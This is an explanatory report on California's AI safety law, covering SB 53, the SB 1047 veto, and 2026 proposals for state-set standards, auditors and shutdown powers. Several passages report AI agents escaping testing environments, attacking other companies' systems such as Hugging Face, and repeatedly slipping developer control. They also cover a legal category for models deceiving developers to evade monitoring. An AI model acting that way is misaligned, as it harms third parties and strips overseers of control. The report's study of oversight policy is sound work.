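# California's plan for state-set AI safety and security standards, and how it goes beyond SB 53

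## What is California proposing, and how did it get there?

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) recommended that the state set minimum safety and security standards for AI developers. Under SB 53, the current law from 2025, each large company instead writes and publishes its own safety rules and must follow them. GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is nonbinding advice to the governor and the legislature. As of December 5, 2026, the legislature has not voted on any of the recommendations.

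A baseline standard is a minimum like this one, which every covered company must meet whatever its own rules say. GovOps proposed several other measures alongside it. The Governor of California's press release for the report, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, wider reporting of safety incidents, and state authority to order a shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

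### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what developers can currently build. The same model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and operate a computer for a user. California Assembly committee staff distinguish such models from the narrower systems that employers, hospitals and courts use to make predictions from historical data.

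SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety rules. These are companies that develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, counting their affiliates. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The proposed baseline standards may apply more broadly, because the Governor of California's press release describes them as standards for all AI developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two companies that come up most often in the California debate.

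Legislators are worried about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could cause mass casualties or very large property damage. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) cites public fears that AI could create a bioweapon or bring down the power grid. Such risks are a small part of what people dislike about AI. The experts who advised the state in 2025 sorted AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*. Deepfakes, biased algorithms and lost jobs all fit into these categories, but none is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless many people die or the property damage is enormous.

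Until recently, the evidence for such risks came mostly from laboratory tests and forecasts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this has changed. It points out that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into outside databases.

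### Four kinds of rule

Much of the argument in California is about what kind of rule should apply to these companies. Restaurant rules can illustrate the options. A city could require a restaurant to print calorie counts on its menu. This is a disclosure rule, which lets the kitchen cook whatever it likes as long as diners can see the numbers. Or the city could require the restaurant to write a procedure for keeping peanuts away from other food, post it by the door and follow it. An inspector could then fine the restaurant for breaking the procedure, but couldn't do anything if the procedure itself was weak.

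A performance standard specifies the result to be achieved, while a prescriptive standard specifies the method. For example, a performance standard might require a restaurant to keep cold food below a certain temperature but let it use any refrigerator that does so. A prescriptive standard might require the kitchen to have a separate sink for washing hands, and a kitchen without one would break the rule even if it were spotless.

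In practice, these rules differ in who decides how much safety is enough. Under a disclosure rule, the public decides by buying or not buying. When a company has to follow its own plan, the company decides. Under a performance or prescriptive standard, the state decides, so officials need to know much more. To enforce a performance standard, they need a reliable way to measure the result, and tests of whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon are much less well understood than thermometers. To write a prescriptive standard, they need to know which method works, and they have to keep revising the rule as methods change.

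SB 53 takes a transparency-based approach, which requires companies to disclose their practices and follow what they disclosed. According to the California Assembly's summary, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it identifies, tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. Under baseline standards, the state would set minimum requirements for every company's framework. These could be performance standards, prescriptive standards or a mixture.

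### SB 1047 and the veto

California had already nearly imposed its own duties on AI developers in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a written safety protocol and undergo an outside review every year. It would also have barred them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

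The bill would also have required companies to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies would have had to be able to turn those models off. Some requirements would have applied to firms that supply computing power for training, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen development.

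The ban on unreasonable risk is a duty of care, a familiar idea from negligence law. It works rather like a performance standard that doesn't specify the required level. The company has to be careful enough, and a court may decide later what counted as enough. Developers can choose their own methods, but they can't be sure in advance that those methods will be sufficient. Baseline standards could specify some of the requirements beforehand, if the state knows what to require.

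The Assembly passed SB 1047 by a wide margin in August 2024, while the Chamber of Commerce and other organizations urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He vetoed it on September 29.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought that covering only the most expensive, large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face stringent standards even for trivial uses. He wrote that such rules might curtail innovation. He wanted any framework to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI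 systems and their capabilities were heading, which he thought the bill lacked.

Newsom's veto left room for a later bill. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's complaint about size had little effect on later policy. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power and companies by revenue. His point about smaller models remains a fair criticism of that law, and it would apply equally to baseline standards if the legislature confined them to large frontier developers. His demand for evidence had more influence and shaped the next two years of policy.

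### The 2025 expert report and SB 53

As he vetoed the bill, Newsom formed a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on what should replace it. The group published a draft in March 2025. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) boils its requests down to a short list:

- make AI companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities;
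- have an independent third party evaluate the models;
- protect whistleblowers;
- assess whether the government needs a system for learning about harmful models.

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June. It endorsed no bill. It offered research-based policy principles that officials "could consider" when writing laws, according to a passage quoted in *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. The report also noted that, in the few months since the draft, evidence had grown that reasoning models can contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks.

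The group's case for disclosure began with how little outsiders knew. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI companies on how much they reveal. Companies averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of models once people use them, according to Mondaq. A legislature with that little information would have trouble writing a sensible technical standard or defending one that companies called unworkable.

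The resulting approach is called "trust but verify". As Ziosi and colleagues explain it, policymakers face an evidence dilemma: acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The "trust" half addresses this by letting companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, design their own precautions, provided they disclose the evidence behind them. The "verify" half gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Each year's disclosures and incident reports should then help the state write the next law.

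The argument is good when a government knows little, but it gets weaker as the government learns more. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, that evidence must eventually help decide whether to adopt firmer rules. The guide accepts this. It says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI governance, and it calls for stronger evaluation and better incident information in California. But it does not treat the experiment as finished, and it was published on November 10, 2026, eight days before GovOps's report.

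Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It left out SB 1047's yearly outside reviews, shutdown capability and bar on releasing unreasonably risky models. Instead, it requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents to the state, with penalties for noncompliance. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. SB 53 put the "trust" half of the formula in place, but the "verify" half was thinner because no outside organization had to confirm that a company's framework was good or that the company was following it.

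### A ballot measure that never reached voters

On December 1, 2025, before SB 53 took effect, a Californian named Alexander Oldham filed an initiative, a proposed statute that goes directly to voters if enough of them sign a petition. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members and far more power over AI companies than any state body has now.

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the commission would decide each year which companies to regulate. Those companies would submit protection plans covering safety, loss of human control and the displacement of workers, and the commission would decide whether to certify them. A company would have to give notice before expanding an AI system's capabilities, and in limited circumstances the commission could delay the expansion. The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent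 catastrophic harm and certify independent evaluators.

Fines could reach 20% of a company's California revenue for certain violations, executives could owe up to $1 million for each knowing violation, and certain kinds of willful misconduct could bring two to six years in prison. Fees and assessments on the companies would have covered most of the running costs, which the office estimated at tens of millions of dollars a year.

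The measure fell between SB 53 and the GovOps proposal. Companies would still have written their own plans, as they do under SB 53, but the commission would have judged those plans against the best practices it had identified, so a company could not have complied by promising little. GovOps's report also includes powers similar to two of the commission's, issuing emergency orders and approving outside evaluators, though these may not have come from the initiative.

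The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) shows that Oldham received clearance to gather signatures for the initiative on February 4, 2026 and needed 546,651 of them by August 3. Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American elections, put the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 for each required signature. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records the measure's withdrawal on February 26, about three weeks after the clearance. Californians never voted on it, so it is not evidence of what the public would have accepted.

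### The executive order of September 2026

The push for firmer rules resumed in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development. Kuang describes Newsom's response as a change of position, since he was now asking for measures from the bill he had vetoed.

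By then the legislature had begun to act on the "verify" half. Newsom had just signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations (IVOs), state-recognized bodies that test and audit AI developers and their models. A companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo testing or audits by an IVO.

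On September 18 Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He justified it by citing the hacking incidents, apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and the absence of federal action. The order set deadlines for putting the new laws into practice, beginning with May 1, 2027 for the criteria and procedures by which IVOs can apply. It also gave GovOps until November 16, 2026 to report on possible changes to state safety law. GovOps was to consult national experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53, and to say whether at least these four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

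1. requiring large frontier developers to host IVOs inside their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident, the kind of event a developer must report to the state, to include a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

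The last item responded to an embarrassing case. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

A governor's order of this type instructs state agencies and puts no new duty on private companies. Newsom asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) correctly reported. Headlines about a kill switch made this less clear.

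Newsom asked about auditors, verification, shutdown and reporting, but not about whether the state should write its own minimum safety rules. Under the second item on his list, companies' documents would have been verified against standards that an IVO judged adequate. The words "at least" in the order left GovOps free to go further, and it recommended that the state set the standards. One possible reason is that an auditor who checks a company against the company's own framework can confirm only that the company kept its promises. And if each IVO chose its own standards, two developers with similar models could face quite different tests.

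### The four advisers

Newsom named the experts on September 23 in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). Jason Goldman, a board member of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and on designing legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier science and technology, was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up to test advanced models.

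They were to advise on the recommendations the order required and consult technical AI safety researchers. The governor's office specifically mentioned proposals for outside verifiers embedded in AI companies and for an emergency shutoff. Goldman said the hardest questions in the field are who verifies a lab's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down.

According to the Governor of California, GovOps developed the report and consulted Cal OES and the panel of four experts. By that account, the proposals carry the administration's authority more than the panel's. News stories sometimes credit the panel with writing the recommendations, as does *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost.

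The panel's membership and timetable also affect how much weight its advice can bear. None of the four members held a listed post at a frontier developer, which protects their independence but also means that the people who run these systems were not represented. All four spoke in favor of governance or independent oversight when Newsom announced their names. Nelson described the question behind the order as "not whether to govern AI, but how", and the panel is a reasonable source on how to govern AI, though it was never set up to test whether the state should. The panel also had less than eight weeks between its announcement and its deadline, whereas the 2025 group published a draft, took public comments and spent months on its final version.

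### From recommendations to bills

GovOps met the deadline, and Newsom released the report on November 18. He had already promoted the recommendations in Washington as a blueprint for state legislation. The Lost Coast Outpost reports that many people expect him to run for president. He will soon leave the governor's office, so much of what happens next depends on his successor.

On December 1, Newsom told an audience in San Francisco that four lawmakers had drafted bills drawing on the report. He did not name them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Two senators have announced related plans: McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations, and Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom also said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could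 start administrative work before any bill passes. Such an order can prepare officials to enforce a standard, but setting the standard still requires a statute.

Newsom wants the legislature to take up the bills in a special session, which would let new laws take effect sooner. But the new legislature will be sworn in on December 7, and Wolffe thinks Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session, if Becerra decides he needs it. Becerra has said he wants to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He has not committed to GovOps's version of them, and calls the report "a starting point that I will build on."

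## What does SB 53 require, and what does it leave to companies?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish safety rules and to report on new models and serious incidents. It also bars them from punishing certain employees who raise concerns. The law does not specify how safe their models must be.

### Which companies and models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and is adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) or other material changes. For example, a foundation model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations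 in the original run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The law can apply before the model is finished, because once training has begun, it is enough that the developer intends to use the amount of computing power that meets the law's threshold.

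A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. A small lab inside a big technology group can therefore count as large, while an independent lab with many investors but little revenue avoids most of the law's duties, even if its models are just as capable. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

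| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | By the same release |
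| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Tell an appropriate authority about imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
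| Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | At all times |

### Which harms count

A catastrophic risk has to meet several conditions at once. It must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release, must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of that harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

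- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

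These conditions leave out some very bad outcomes. If criminals used a model to run thousands of separate scams that cost victims $2 billion in total, the losses would not qualify because they would not come from a single incident. If a hacker used a model to shut down a power grid and directed it closely throughout, the attack would fall outside the second category because it had human oversight. Expert help from a model with a nerve agent would fall inside the first category, however closely the user directed the model.

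The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) explains why legislators chose these behaviors. The expert group that Newsom convened after his 2024 veto had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. Committee staff thought each behavior on the list would previously have required expert knowledge. For instance, a search engine can point someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model may be able to explain how to make one.

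### What a framework must discuss

A large developer's frontier AI framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations, based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
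- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- running internal governance that makes sure staff carry out all of this;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

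A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards for a model. For example, a company might set one at the ability to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. SB 53 lets companies use several tiers of thresholds, with stronger precautions at each.

The last item on the list matters because developers often run their newest models internally before releasing them. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents were running on experimental OpenAI models and should have stayed inside the company's research environment, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A framework that covered only released products would not have applied to those models.

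### Reports on new models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to include basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

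Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model.

A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore use a model in-house indefinitely without publishing a report on it.

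Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. This requirement does not itself set how many assessments a company must make or how thorough they must be, which depends on the company's framework. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public.

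Companies may also black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not specify who may ask to see the full version, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request it.

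### Incident reports

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

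The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. It must still file the ordinary report with Cal OES afterwards. New York's legislature had already passed a bill with a 72-hour deadline for all critical incidents.

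The 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident. SB 53 sets no deadline for discovery, so poor monitoring could give a company more time to report. The attorney general's complaint notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Members of the public can also send reports to Cal OES. The agency must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES must issue an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to order a developer to fix whatever went wrong.

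Three of the four definitions depend on actual harm. Legislators made this choice late, narrowing some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly's analysis. Under the final text, if a foreign spy copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

This also helps explain why state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The agents broke into computer systems, but a break-in alone is not a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss. Only the fourth category requires no harm, and it covers deception of the developer rather than an attack on another company. OpenAI might have had to report if the agents had deceived its staff to escape monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety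 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom rejected before it, thinks the rejection was a mistake. GovOps has since proposed a wider definition.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

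Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but it must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to pay her legal fees and can block the punishment while the case continues.

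The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes engineers who train models but have no such responsibility. It also excludes contractors, whom legislators removed late in the process. According to the committee analysis, this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws) without protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argues that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

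"Illusion" is a bit strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees, and that law protects people who report legal violations. Breaking a published framework violates SB 53, so an ordinary engineer at a large developer has legal protection if she reports that the company broke its framework. She has much less protection if she reports something she thinks is dangerous but the framework allows.

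### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, even if it turns out to be wrong.

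A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Repeated violations could add up to more, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. If a company ignored its framework for a month, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or 30.

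SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, publish transparency reports and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it sets civil penalties only for large developers.

The bigger practical problem is finding violations. SB 53 does not give any agency the right to inspect a lab, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems about right for the law as it stands, although the quarterly summaries give Cal OES a little more information.

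The attorney general can also use older laws, because SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community. Bonta is seeking court orders as well as penalties, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for money. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

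The complaint also shows how hard it is for outsiders to get information from a company. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### Where the requirements stop

The central provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten subjects. A company that neglects any of these duties can face a penalty. However, the provision doesn't specify what the company's approach to each safety subject must be.

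SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards, rather than requiring them to incorporate those standards. A company would probably comply if it explained that it had studied a particular standard, found it unsuitable for frontier models and followed only two of its recommendations. "Incorporating" arguably implies adopting at least something, but the law doesn't specify which standards or how much of them.

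SB 53 also leaves the substance of the other subjects to the company. A company has to describe its approach to using third parties, but it can use them sparingly. Its transparency report must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it can report none unless its framework promised more. The company also picks its own thresholds, because the law refers to those "used by the large frontier developer". It must review its risk assessments as part of deciding whether to release a model, but no result would require it to hold the model back.

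SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which risks a company has to write about. The law does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses such a risk, whereas SB 1047 would have barred models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The California Assembly's analysis likewise describes the bill as setting no particular standards and only requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. In November 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) similarly concluded that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

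SB 53 still sets a minimum of sorts by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company that published only a statement of good intentions, or announced that it didn't assess catastrophic risk, would arguably have no framework and could face a penalty. But the definition concerns whether protocols exist, so it is much harder to use against a company whose protocols are weak.

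In the act's opening findings, which state its purpose, the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings can help a court interpret a law, but this one does not create a duty, and no later section of the act makes due care a duty.

The duty to comply with one's own framework can also discourage specific promises. Suppose one company promises not to release a model above a certain threshold until two outside laboratories have confirmed that its safeguards work, while a rival promises to "consider relevant test results" before release. If both release such a model after a quick internal check, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend the vaguer promise, although customers, employees and concern for reputation may push companies to be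 more specific.

### Who can change a framework

A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No state agency has to approve the change, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to make or demand changes.

A company may therefore lower its own standards. It could raise a capability threshold so that its next model falls below it, or drop a promise to use outside testers. It would have to publish its reasons, and those could not be materially false. But SB 53 does not define a sufficient justification, so even an embarrassing one, such as that competitors don't do the same, would be acceptable under the text.

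SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework after making it, so the company could apparently change a rule and act on the new version weeks before telling the public. If it released a model in that time, its transparency report would have to summarize the steps it took under the framework, which might reveal the change sooner. If the model was used only internally, the public might not learn of the change until the 30 days were up.

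By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine the law's scope. It must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and aim for definitions that a company can apply to itself before it starts training and that outsiders can check. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change these definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final law, the department only advises, and the legislature must pass a new statute to change them. The yearly review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, or the contents of frameworks.

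Cal OES's one rulemaking power is to let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

### Why legislators left the standards to companies

The main reason was that companies knew much more than the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 report by an expert group, argued that frontier labs have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. It compared them with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. It recommended getting such knowledge to policymakers and outside experts early. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the tobacco comparison as a reason for the transparency reports.

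The legislature found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 would make this existing practice compulsory, which made the bill easier for companies to accept. Anthropic supported it and, in a letter to the committee, praised disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Some industry groups still opposed the bill, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

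Speed was another consideration. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A company can rewrite its framework within days of discovering a new danger, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute, but the company can also weaken its framework just as quickly.

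*Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, puts most weight on the evidence that companies' disclosures should provide for later rules. Its writers included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group and has since joined Anthropic, so the guide is partly a defense of the approach by people who helped create it. It still treats important questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be.

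SB 53 lets a developer decide both which tests to run for dangerous capabilities and how much danger the public should accept. The argument from expertise is stronger for the first decision, because a developer is well placed to know which test will reveal a dangerous capability in its own model. It has no special expertise in how much danger is acceptable, and it makes money by releasing the model.

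The argument from evidence depends on the state receiving the evidence. SB 53's annual reports on incidents, whistleblower complaints and definitions start coming due on January 1, 2027, about six weeks after GovOps recommended state-set standards. GovOps could not have waited for them and still met Newsom's deadline. The incident reports may also contain little, because developers don't have to report most near misses. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report an attack by hundreds of escaped agents on another company's servers, though a legislature would want to study such an event before writing a safety standard.

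## How well have safety rules written by companies worked?

The record so far is poor. Researchers who scored companies' frameworks in 2025 found most of them vague about what the company would do and when. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents that then attacked another company. Still, OpenAI published a lot about the failure and changed its practices within weeks. State-set standards also might not have prevented everything that went wrong.

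### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

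In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored what the twelve documents commit each company to do. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Their criteria came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the team was partly grading companies against its own proposal.

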